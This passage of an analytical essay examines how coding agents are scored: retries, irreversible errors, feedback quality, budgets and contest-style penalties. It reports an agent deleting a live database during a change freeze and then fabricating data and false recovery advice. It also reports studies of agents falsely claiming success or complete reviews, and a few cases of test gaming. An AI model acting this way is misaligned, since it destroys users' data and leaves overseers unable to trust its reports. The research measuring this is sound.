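| Reports before the third attempt | 45 | 45.5 |
| Total reports | 95 | 110.5 |
| Tasks solved in the end | 59.5 | 68.2 |

Tool A solves 8.7 more tasks but needs 15.5 more reports. It is the better choice only if each report takes less than about 56% of the time a solved task saves. If a solved task saves a developer 30 minutes, the limit is about 17 minutes per report.

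Tool A would remain well ahead if the developer only had to copy an error message into a chat, which takes seconds. If the developer has to click through an application for half an hour to find each fault, tool W is better despite its lower final score. When the agent retries alone, the developer spends no time on reports, so only the last row matters, apart from the computing the retries use.

People still step in often, though less than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff, average human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It also reports that the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and that by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted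 more than 45 minutes.

New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction. Premise 1 therefore fits long unattended runs much better than a typical session, in which the user sees many intermediate states and helps to change them.

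### Errors that a retry cannot undo

Most coding benchmarks are designed to make Premise 2 true. SWE-bench grades only the agent's patch, on a fresh copy of the project, so an unrelated file that the agent deleted is still there during grading unless the patch deletes it too. Anthropic's guide recommends starting every test run from a clean environment so that leftover files cannot distort the next result.

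This is good practice for a fair test, but live systems have no such reset. In one failed run described by Zhao and colleagues, the agent had to set up a shared folder with rules about who could open it. It mistook a message about a missing program for a lack of permission and set up the folder in the wrong place. The folder disappeared with the test container, but on a company's server it would have remained even after a correct second attempt.

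A database migration, which changes how a live database stores its data, can do more damage. Suppose an agent has to split a column of full names into first names and surnames, and deletes the old column before copying its contents. A second migration can create the right columns, but the names are lost unless somebody kept a backup.

Deploying a faulty program has effects outside the program. If the bookkeeping company in the earlier example had released the agent's first patch, some customers would have received refunds a cent short. The second patch would correct future refunds but not the ones already paid. A message to a customer is even harder to take back, because sending a corrected version leaves the customer with two messages. If the first message was delivered despite an apparent error, the retry itself creates the duplicate.

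Such actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did with these calls, so both figures are estimates.

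Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect a larger share of episodes. If these calls were spread evenly, an episode with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so an average over all uses is a poor guide to whether premise 2 holds for a particular use. The share of irreversible calls also includes actions that were correct.

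### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from Replit, which makes tools for building software, when the agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then made the problem worse. SFist (2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, it fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. But Lemkin tried a rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, as the software blogger Vanlightly describes. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes.

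The loss was reversible, although the incident is often told as a story of permanent loss. It could be reversed because Replit's platform had a saved copy and Lemkin decided to ignore the agent. The agent's ability to recover played no part, and without the saved copy the deletion would have been final.

A test of the database after the rollback would have found the records in place, but not shown that they had been missing, that the agent had then given false advice, or that a person had restored them. Even a successful rollback on Replit discards any other work done since the last saved point.

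### Scoring a mistake that cannot be undone

If a mistake cannot be undone, its effects are still there when the episode ends, so a final check can detect it if the check covers everything the agent could change. For the migration, the grader would have to compare the customers' names with the originals as well as test the new columns. For a task that involves email, it would have to read every message the agent sent.

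Temporary harm is harder to catch this way. If a faulty deployment takes a shop offline for an hour and the agent then repairs it, the end state shows no problem, and only a record of the whole episode shows the outage. A grader that checks only the end state can miss serious harm because its check is too narrow or because the harm is already over.

One remedy is to count a task as solved only if the agent finished it without causing serious harm. The rule should not cover errors in general, since most successful runs contain errors that the agent corrects without consequences. A run that destroys a database would still score the same as one that leaves the task unfinished.

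Suppose tools C and D each carry out 1,000 live migrations. With C, 950 end with a working database structure, but 10 of those destroy customer data in the process. With D, 900 end with a working structure, and one of those destroys data. C has the higher final score, 950 to 900, and still leads by 940 to 899 if the runs that destroyed data are excluded.

The result changes if the score subtracts a penalty for each loss. If one loss cancels out the benefit of L successful migrations, C scores 940 − 10L and D scores 899 − L, so D is better once L is greater than about 4.6. Few companies would accept losing customer data in return for five successful migrations, so most should choose D. A benchmark can't set L for every user, but it can report losses separately so that users can apply their own value.

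Only the first try counts for a single irreversible action, such as sending a message. When an agent performs many such actions, the relevant score is close to pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that gets each message right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of sending 20 messages without a mistake. Anthropic's guide recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time.

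### Uses that leave the two premises standing

Premises 1 and 2 are both true when the agent works unattended on a separate copy and cannot affect anything outside it. A developer might assign a bug in the evening, let the agent test and revise its patch overnight, and look at the result in the morning. The developer doesn't have to look at the failed versions, which disappear with the copy. Much of the work that SWE-bench is modeled on can be done this way.

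| Use | Who finds the fault | What a failed try leaves behind | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight bug fix on a separate copy | The agent | Nothing | Final resolution rate |
| Building an application in conversation | The user | Usually nothing | Success at first handover, and number of corrective messages |
| Deployment with a quick rollback | Monitoring tools or customers | An outage | Final resolution rate, and harm during the episode |
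| Live migration without a backup | Often the customers | Lost data | Success of the first live action |

A developer can often move a risky task into the first row by having the agent rehearse on a copy. The agent could run the migration on a duplicate of the database as often as necessary before a person approves a single run on the live system. Failed rehearsals would do no harm, so the final result on the duplicate would be the right measure of the agent's preparation. The live migration could still be tried only once, and its success would depend on how closely the duplicate matched the real database.

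## Whether the agent can know that it has failed

A rehearsal on a copy helps only if the agent can tell when it has gone wrong. In benchmarks that allow retries, the grader usually reports every failure. Premise 3 of the argument for final scores holds only if agents get equally good feedback in real use.

### Six kinds of feedback

Feedback can reveal that an attempt failed, and it may also show why. The table lists six kinds, roughly from most to least informative.

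| Feedback | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The grading tests | Every failure that affects the score, often with its location | Nothing that the score counts |
| Visible tests written by people | Damage to behaviour the tests already cover | Usually the newly requested behaviour |
| Tests the agent writes | Whether the code does what the agent thinks the user wants | Misreadings of the request |
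| Error messages | Where the program crashed | Wrong results without a crash |
| A user's complaint | A fault that matters to the user | Faults nobody has noticed yet |
| None | Nothing | Anything the agent doesn't spot by reading its own code |

The order is not strict. In the bill-splitting example, an agent that overlooks refunds won't write a test for them, and the program won't crash when it handles one. A customer's complaint may be the first sign of the fault. Complaints tend to be late and vague, but they don't depend on how the agent understood the request.

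Some benchmarks, such as *SWE-Together* (2026), now count how often an agent needs correcting. On its 109 interactive tasks, stronger models generally needed less correction. Of the seven models compared, MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest scores and needed the most correction.

### The grader's verdict as a signal to stop

When a harness shows the agent the results of the grading tests, as in Aider's benchmark and *FC-SWE*, the agent also learns when to stop. It never stops at a wrong solution while it has attempts left or reworks a correct one. Without those results, it has to decide for itself whether it has finished.

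Suppose an agent notices only a share d of its failures and submits the rest as finished work. With two attempts, its final resolution rate is

h₁ + (1 − h₁) × d × h₂

where h₁ is the share of tasks that the first attempt solves and h₂ is the share of retried tasks that the second solves. When the grader reports every failure, d is 1 and the formula gives Resolved@2.

This can change which tool ranks first. In the earlier example, tool W leads on the first attempt and tool A recovers from more of its failures. The table shows their final scores after up to three attempts, assuming both tools detect the same share of their failures.

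| Failures noticed | Tool W | Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| 71% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Half | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| None | 50.0% | 35.0% |

Tool A leads only if it notices more than about 71% of its failures. A benchmark that reports every failure to the agent would rank A first, but W would be better for a user whose agent notices only half of its failures.

A final score that relies on the grader's verdict is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well the agent would do on work without such tests. The agent could occasionally do better in real use, for instance when a programmer explains a fault more clearly than the test output does.

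### TDFlow with and without the grading tests

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) compared two sources of tests in *TDFlow*. Their system repeats a fixed loop up to ten times. One sub-agent reads the failing tests and proposes a patch, and the system runs the tests. Other sub-agents then examine each remaining failure with a debugger and write reports for the next patch.

TDFlow resolved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified when people wrote the tests. When a language model wrote them as part of the workflow, TDFlow resolved 69.8% according to the paper's introduction and 68.0% according to its table of results.

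The human-written tests were the benchmark's own grading tests. TDFlow could read their code and run them after every patch, so its 94.3% is not comparable with ordinary results on the benchmark. Cheating does not explain the score. Patches could not change the tests, and three programmers who inspected the runs found only three cases of test gaming, which the researchers counted as failures.

Most of the gap probably comes from the tests, because GPT-5 wrote the patches in both conditions and the repair loop was the same. But its exact size is uncertain, because the researchers could not run 45 of the 500 tasks and the two rates may have different denominators. Of the two possible totals, only 455 can give a rate of 94.3% (429 tasks), and only 500 can give 68.0% (340 tasks). If those are the right counts, the gap on a common denominator would be 18 to 20 percentage points instead of about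 26.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a reliable verdict from the effect of the information in the tests. A grading test shows exactly what result is needed to pass, which the issue may leave unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests in the other condition, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

Han and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter who writes a test if the test is valid, meaning that it fails before the developer's fix and passes after it. When all of the model's own tests were valid, TDFlow resolved 93.3% of tasks. But a model is more likely to write valid tests for clear, easy issues, which it is also more likely to fix. An agent also can't check validity this way while it works, because the developer's fix doesn't exist yet.

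Access to the grading tests did not guarantee a high score. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, all systems used GPT-4.1 and could see those tests. TDFlow resolved 88.8% of the tasks it could run, Agentless 61.0% and SWE-agent 49.0%. Analysing the failures also helped, since TDFlow's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 94.3% to 87.2% without the debugging sub-agents.

### Twenty requests without a verdict

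Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave the agent no verdict. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request asks for a change the developers made. A language model wrote the description of each change, based mainly on the tests the developers had added.

The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request. It can run the program and write its own tests, and it submits when it believes it has finished. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the work was correct.

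The ten models completed 93% to 97% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code, but on average they completed only 51% of the chains.

The grader checked 55,545 submissions across all the models' first runs through the chains. About 6.5% were silent misses, where the agent submitted work that failed the request's own tests. About 2.5% caused a regression by breaking a test that had passed before. Some did both, so 8.6% introduced a new failure of either kind.

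Even a low failure rate adds up over 20 requests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, first failed at a rate of about 2.8% per request. At that rate, it would complete 20 requests without a failure about 57% of the time (0.972²⁰), close to the 55.7% in its first runs.

Cuadron and Gupta score each chain in two ways. The final-state score counts a chain as complete if the project passes all the hidden tests after request 20. The strict score also requires that every request pass when the agent submits it and that no passing test break at any point. The table gives averages over eight runs per chain for six of the models.

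| Model | Final-state score | Strict score | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

In one chain, based on a small library called lkml, requests 2 and 3 called for a text format without a colon after the name, and Claude Fable 5 complied. At request 4, the agent noticed that two of the project's old tests still required the colon. The benchmark had hidden the developers' updated versions of these tests, so the agent was misled and put the colon back. All the visible tests passed, but hidden tests from requests 2 and 3 now failed. They passed again after request 7, and the project was correct at the end. The final-state score counts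 this chain as a success, while the strict score counts it as a failure.

Each request allows only one submission, so the strict score resembles an early-attempt pass rate and the final-state score is a final resolution rate. Ranking the ten models by the strict score instead of the final-state score changes their order slightly. GLM-5.3-Flash rises from sixth to third, and GPT-6 Astra drops from third to fifth. The gaps between these models are small enough to be due to chance.

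The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, so their failures did not come from skipping tests. Of the failed submissions, 59% followed a test run with no failures. Submissions after such a run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request can make the same mistake in both its code and its tests.

Undetected mistakes also affected later work. In a related experiment, five models failed the next request's tests in 22% to 30% of cases after an undetected mistake, compared with 4% to 17% after correct work. Part of this difference arose because harder requests tended to follow the mistakes. When three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' code instead of their own, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

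Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the misses. After rerunning disputed cases, a judge model attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures, or 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. In nearly all the failed cases, though, another model or run had passed the same request from a correct starting point.

### What one message can change

In a further experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave the agent one chance to repair each failed request, telling it only that verification had failed. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points.

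More specific feedback worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after receiving the bare message once, and a total of 54% to 59% by the eighth round when the message was repeated after each failed repair. A single message naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds of the bare message. Starting a new conversation without any message did not help.

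A user who says only "it still doesn't work" can therefore help the agent. But in this experiment the agent received that message after every failure, including faults that a user might not notice for weeks.

Another AI model is a poor substitute for such a verifier. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and let the models run tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

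### False completion

A false completion occurs when an agent stops and reports success although it has not solved the task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Aman Mehta (2026) analyzed 1,750 runs and found that GPT-5 submitted work in every trial but solved only 44%. Jarmak (2026) uses this analysis to illustrate the problem in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

The two percentages come from 250 of those runs. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1,000 runs in total, and then did 750 more with added instructions. The table covers the original 1,000, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

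| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the task | Submitted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. The wrong patches for a given task were much more alike than patches for different tasks, which suggests that the model kept misreading the issue in the same way. Claude and GPT-5 misread one of these tasks in all ten of their combined runs. It appears to be the Astropy task from Liufu and colleagues' experiment, which a far smaller model solved after seeing output from the grading tests.

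Asking GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code did not help overall. The model solved 44.0% of runs with this instruction and 44.4% without it. A test based on a misreading of the issue would pass with the wrong fix.

An agent can submit its best effort and admit that it doesn't work, so submitting a patch does not always mean claiming success. Mehta did not score the closing messages. Mehta describes Gemini's missing submissions as honest failures, but in one example the model repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps. A stop should count as honest only if the agent states that it has not solved the task.

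*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines whether agents reported success or failure, including in one set of runs from AppWorld, where agents write code to handle personal tasks such as payments. Of the 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent reported an outcome, it reported success in 75.8%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes runs in which the agent stopped without reporting.

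In simulated customer service, newer models falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline cases and 47% of failed retail cases, but in only 3% of failed telecom cases. The simulated telecom customers could check the result themselves, which may have discouraged false claims, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

False reports remain common in more recent models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file, even though one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times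 as often as agents that had read every file.

A final resolution rate gives zero both to a failure that the agent reports and to a failure that it reports as a success, but the two affect the user very differently. Suppose tools E and F each solve 70 of 100 tasks. E reports success on all 100, while F reports success on 75 and correctly reports failure on the other 25. A user of F knows that those 25 tasks need attention, and 93% of F's success reports are true. A user of E has to check all 100 tasks to find the 30 failures.

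A benchmark could measure whether an agent recognizes its failures by comparing the agent's final report with the grader's result. It should publish the share of failures that the agent admits alongside the final resolution rate, because an agent that always reports failure would never falsely claim success. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic already scores false completion claims in the safety reports for its Claude 5 models.

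Mehta also recommends including tasks where the right answer is to change nothing. In a small test with ten bugs that had already been fixed, all four models still edited the code in most runs. GPT-5 left the code alone most often, in 40% of runs.

### When a team's own tests are good enough

Defenders of final scores can reply that many teams have good tests and use continuous integration, a service that builds the software and runs its tests after each change. An agent that sees those results gets much better feedback than the agents in BOBA did.

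The reply is strong for regressions. Most regressions in BOBA broke hidden tests from an earlier request in the same chain, and few broke only the project's original tests, which the agent could run. A real team would normally keep the tests for each new feature in the project, so continuous integration would catch most of these regressions. In a separate comparison by Cuadron and Gupta, showing two models the tests from earlier requests raised their success on the next request by four to five points.

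An agent is less able to detect its failure when the task asks for new behaviour. In only 29% of the new failures in BOBA did the agent break something that had worked before. In the rest, it failed only the tests for the new request, and continuous integration can't catch such a failure until somebody writes those tests. The same is true of a typical SWE-bench task, because the fail-to-pass test usually arrives with the developer's fix.

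The reply therefore holds fully when the tests for the requested result exist before the agent starts. They do when a team reorganises code without changing what it does, or when a developer reports a bug with a test that reproduces it. They also do when a team writes tests before each feature, although studies cited by Han and colleagues found that this adds 16% to 35% to development time.

The tests don't have to be perfectly reliable to help. Cuadron and Gupta simulated false alarms for two models on 100 chains. A perfect verifier raised completion from 49% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and from 44% to 60% for GPT-5.6. A verifier that wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten lowered those gains by at most two points, but one that rejected half of them reduced completion to 53% and 47%.

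The test results also have to reach the agent in time for it to repair a fault before the next request. In the single-message experiment, the next request failed in 3% to 12% of cases after a successful repair and in 23% to 31% when the fault remained. The unrepaired faults were probably harder, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test suite that runs only once a night gives weaker protection to an agent that handles 20 requests in an afternoon.

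## What retries cost and how budgets change the ranking

An agent that notices every failure still needs enough budget to try again. The argument for final scores assumes (premise 4) that the agent has about the same budget in use as in the test. Most leaderboards rank systems by resolve rate alone, which *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* describes as "treating resources as effectively unlimited". A final score means little unless the budget is reported with it. In the earlier example, tool A solves 35% of tasks with one attempt and 84% with five.

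Researchers can cap attempts, steps, tokens, money or time, and they don't always apply the same caps to every tool. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent could use up to 120 commands, five dollars and 2,400 seconds per turn, while OpenCode had only the time limit.

The score also depends on whether the agent can track its budget. The same researchers told mini-SWE-agent after each command how many commands it had run, because without this count it tended to use its whole budget exploring and submit nothing. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), showing the agent its remaining budget raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 18.6 percentage points, to 55.4%, with a cap of 50 tool calls.

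### A cap on attempts and a cap on money

When both tools get the same number of attempts, tool W leads through the second attempt and tool A leads from the third. Suppose an attempt costs one dollar with W and two dollars with A, and the user caps spending per task instead of the number of attempts.

| Cap per task | W's attempts | Solved by W | A's attempts | Solved by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
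| $2 | 2 | 55.0% | 1 | 35.0% |
| $4 | 4 | 63.6% | 2 | 54.5% |
| $6 | 6 | 70.5% | 3 | 68.2% |
| $8 | 8 | 76.1% | 4 | 77.7% |
| $10 | 10 | 80.6% | 5 | 84.4% |

With a cap of three attempts, A leads by almost nine points. With a cap of six dollars, which also gives A three attempts, W leads by about two points, assuming it keeps recovering 10% of its remaining failures. If W's fourth and later attempts solved nothing, it would stay at 59.5% and A would already lead at six dollars.

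Published data suggest that a cap could reverse a real ranking too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, examined runs of two autonomous agents on SWE-bench Verified, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands resolved 53.0% of the tasks and Tools + Claude, a simpler harness, resolved 49.0%. But 80% of Tools + Claude's successful runs ended within 19 rounds of interaction, while OpenHands took 25 rounds to reach the same share. The median successful OpenHands run took 16 rounds.

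If both agents had to finish within 19 rounds, Tools + Claude would resolve about 39% of the tasks. OpenHands would resolve about 32%, assuming its successful runs ended at an even rate between rounds 16 and 25. Tools + Claude would then lead by about seven points, although its final resolution rate was four points lower. These estimates are rough because a harness could submit the unfinished patch at the cap, and some of those patches would be correct.

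### The price of one more solved task

The cost of retrying depends on how often a tool needs to retry. With a cap of three attempts, W averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.95 attempts per task, and A averages 1 + 0.65 + 0.455 = 2.105.

| | Tool W | Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $1.95 | $4.21 |
| Tasks solved | 59.5% | 68.15% |
| Cost per solved task | $3.28 | $6.18 |

The last row, where A looks about twice as expensive, understates what a user pays for choosing A over W. A costs $2.26 more per task and solves 8.65 percentage points more of the tasks, so each additional solved task costs 2.26 / 0.0865, or about $26. A is the better choice only if an unsolved task costs the user more than that.

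Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, express the same trade-off as a utility:

U = λQ − cost

Q is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the value of a solved task. If λ is $20, W is worth an average of $9.95 per task and A is worth $9.42. If λ is $30, A is worth more, at $16.24 compared with $15.90 for W.

The user can also change the cap. An attempt that costs c dollars and solves a share h of the tasks it receives costs c / h dollars per solved task. For W's retries, that is 1 / 0.10, or 10 dollars. Someone willing to pay 26 dollars for another solved task should therefore let W try a fourth time before switching to A, provided that W's recovery rate stays near 0.10.

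The figures change if a person has to review every failed attempt. W averages 1.355 failed attempts per task, and A averages 1.4235.

| Cost of reviewing a failed attempt | W, per solved task | A, per solved task | Each additional task solved by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.28 | $6.18 | $26 |
| $10 | $26.05 | $27.07 | $34 |
| $20 | $48.82 | $47.95 | $42 |

A's attempts cost twice as much as W's, but A is cheaper per solved task once a review costs more than about 15 dollars. W's retries fail nine times out of ten, and somebody has to review each failure. At 20 dollars per review, the cost per solved task is 22 dollars for W's first attempts, 190 dollars for W's retries and 53 dollars for A's retries. Most users of W would do better to stop after one attempt, although retrying would look better on a benchmark where retries are free.

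### When more work stops paying

Liu and colleagues conclude that continued interaction has "sharply diminishing returns". In their data, 80% of OpenHands's successful runs ended within 25 rounds, while 80% of its failed runs ended within 54. Even so, a 25-round cap would remove a fifth of the successes and lower the resolve rate from 53% to about 42%.

Failed runs may be long because hard tasks take longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer on average than its successful ones. The researchers then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On these tasks, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs.

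Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent had more steps for the same task. The first mixes easy and hard tasks, and the second mixes agents, with stronger ones perhaps tending to take more steps. Run length is therefore a poor reason to stop an agent. Stopping work on the 55 tasks that no agent solved, which made up 11% of the benchmark, would have saved at most 12.4% of the computation.

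Yang and colleagues measured the value of continued work more directly. They replayed about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models, graded the intermediate patches and calculated the cost up to each command. They could then compare stopping early with continuing in the same run, so differences between tasks and agents did not affect the comparison.

Qwen3.6-27B, running in mini-SWE-agent, ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in at least 80% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had. In *Termination Lag*, Cim and colleagues similarly found that 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical solved run came after the first correct patch.

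In 386 new runs, ending the run once the same patch had passed the agent's tests twice saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 percentage point. By the utility formula, this rule is worthwhile if a solved task is worth less than about 23 times the price of a run. However, the uncertainty is large. A two-point loss would halve that threshold, and the experiment could not rule out a larger loss.

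The rule's effect also depends on the harness and model. In SWE-agent, the rule lowered the same model's resolve rate by 2.8 points, because the agent changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the affected runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the resolve rate by 0.9 points.

With perfect hindsight, Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent could have cut its cost by 75% without solving fewer tasks. About half of that saving would have come from stopping as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning runs that never succeeded. The agent can't reliably tell when its patch is correct or when a run won't succeed. In about 30% of the runs where its own tests passed, the hidden tests still failed.

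Cheaper runs don't always have lower scores. *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when an agent should stop. With GPT-5-mini, it cut mini-SWE-agent's cost by 19%, and the resolve rate rose from 55.6% to 56.6%. It cut Agentless's cost by 55%, and the resolve rate rose from 33.2% to 41.0%.

A larger cap has no effect if agents stop well before it. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), nine combinations of model and harness had two hours per task but averaged only 8 to 18 minutes. The most expensive combination had the lowest score. *BeyondSWE* (2026) likewise found that results level off or decline in runs that use many tokens, though harder tasks could explain part of this.

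Extra time can also improve one measure and leave another almost unchanged. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) asked agents to write tests with mock objects, which stand in for other parts of a program. With a longer time limit, many more of the tests ran, but the mocks' ability to behave like the parts they replaced did not improve as much. The shorter limit had mostly prevented the agents from finishing their repairs.

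### Choosing between real agents on a budget

The calculation for W and A assumes that the user knows each tool's success rate and price. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, found that published results often leave both uncertain. They compared 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs.

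The run with the highest score cost $170.78, and another that solved seven fewer tasks cost $34.16. If the difference in tasks solved is real, each additional solved task cost about $20. But the data are not enough to establish that the more expensive agent is better. On 48 tasks, two agents must differ on at least six to pass the usual significance test, even if every difference favours the same agent. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and the researchers estimate that a benchmark of this size can reliably detect a true gap only if it is about 21 percentage points or more. The gap here was 14.6 points. The more expensive agent may still be better, but a buyer would need results on more tasks to find out.

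The published costs were sometimes badly wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from token records using a single price list. The typical published figure was accurate, but one run listed at $489.29 had cost $41.76, making the listed figure 11.7 times too high. Its records appear to count cached tokens (stored text that the model can reuse at a discount) twice. The listed costs for runs of OpenAI's o3 were five times too high because the leaderboard still used prices from before a price cut.

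Testing agents only on moderately difficult tasks also made them look about 20% cheaper than they were. The hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, 1.69 times as much as the moderate ones, and agents failed them more often. These figures exclude the cost of human review.

A buyer can still narrow the choice of agents cheaply. In a method called successive halving, the buyer spends the same small amount on testing each agent, drops the half with the lowest scores, and repeats with the rest. In simulations on the recorded runs, spending $354 this way found an affordable agent that was indistinguishable, on this data, from the best affordable one in 80% of cases. Testing every agent on every task cost $5,400. However, the simulated buyer knew the price of each test in advance, which a real buyer wouldn't.

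Agents with equal scores can also differ in how many steps they take and how much money they use. In *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*, Plantenberg and Damonte tested models in Junie, a JetBrains coding agent. On one private benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved exactly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.7. Opus averaged 184 steps and $2.79 per run, and Gemini averaged 271 steps and $1.24. A 200-step cap would probably cut off more of Gemini's runs, and a $2 cap more of Opus's. The benchmark's designers could therefore break the tie in either model's favor by choosing whether to cap steps or dollars.

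On a wider set of 522 tasks, GPT-5.5 resolved 51.5% and Qwen 3.6 27B resolved 38.9% at 3% of the cost per run. Each additional task GPT-5.5 solved therefore cost about as much as 7.7 of its runs. That may be worth it if a developer would otherwise spend an afternoon on the bug, but not if the bug can wait.

### How programming contests charge for retries

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a five-hour contest for university teams, also has to score retries, because teams can resubmit a program after judges reject it. The rules for the 2026 World Finals rank teams first by the number of problems solved and then by total time. For each solved problem, the time is measured from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, with 20 minutes added for every earlier rejection other than a compilation error. Unsolved problems add no time, however often the team tried.

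These rules penalize retries less than leaving a problem unsolved. The final scoreboard for the World Finals in Baku (ICPC, 2025) includes a clear reversal between first attempts and final results.

| Team | Solved at first submission | Solved in the end | Rejections on solved problems | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg State University | 4 | 11 | 10 | 1,478 |
| The University of Tokyo | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1,116 |

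St. Petersburg won despite 200 penalty minutes. Tokyo was faster and far more accurate on first submissions, but St. Petersburg solved more problems, and the rules compare times only between teams that have solved the same number. A ranking by first submissions would have put Tokyo well ahead.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a similar contest for AI agents in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*. Each agent receives 12 problems and a budget of credits to spend on tokens, hints and tests. A rejected submission adds a penalty only to the credit total used to break ties. The researchers chose this format partly because they expected penalties to discourage careless guessing. But in their main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro won about 70% of the contests by attempting many problems and submitting often. GPT-5-Codex submitted more accurately and had a higher best score (29 to Gemini's 19), but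 attempted fewer problems.

The researchers also varied the budget. Gemini's average score fell from 13.2 to 8.3 when they halved it and barely changed, at 13.0, when they doubled it. They conclude that ability limits the leading agents more than budget does. The evidence is weak, because GPT-5-Codex's score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 whether they halved its budget or doubled it. Something other than the budget, perhaps chance, must account for much of that drop.

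In a coding benchmark with hundreds of tasks, ties are rare, so an ICPC penalty would hardly ever affect the ranking. Designers could instead subtract a fraction p of a solved task for each rejection. The ranking then depends heavily on whether they also penalize rejections on unsolved tasks. Over 100 tasks with three attempts each, W has 14 rejections on tasks it eventually solves and A has 46.8. If only these count, as in the ICPC, W overtakes A once p exceeds about 0.26. If every rejection counts, W has 135.5 and A has 142.4, and W overtakes A only if p exceeds about 1.26. The ICPC's exemption for unsolved problems would therefore disadvantage an agent that recovers often, because it penalizes rejections that come before a success but not those on tasks that are never solved.

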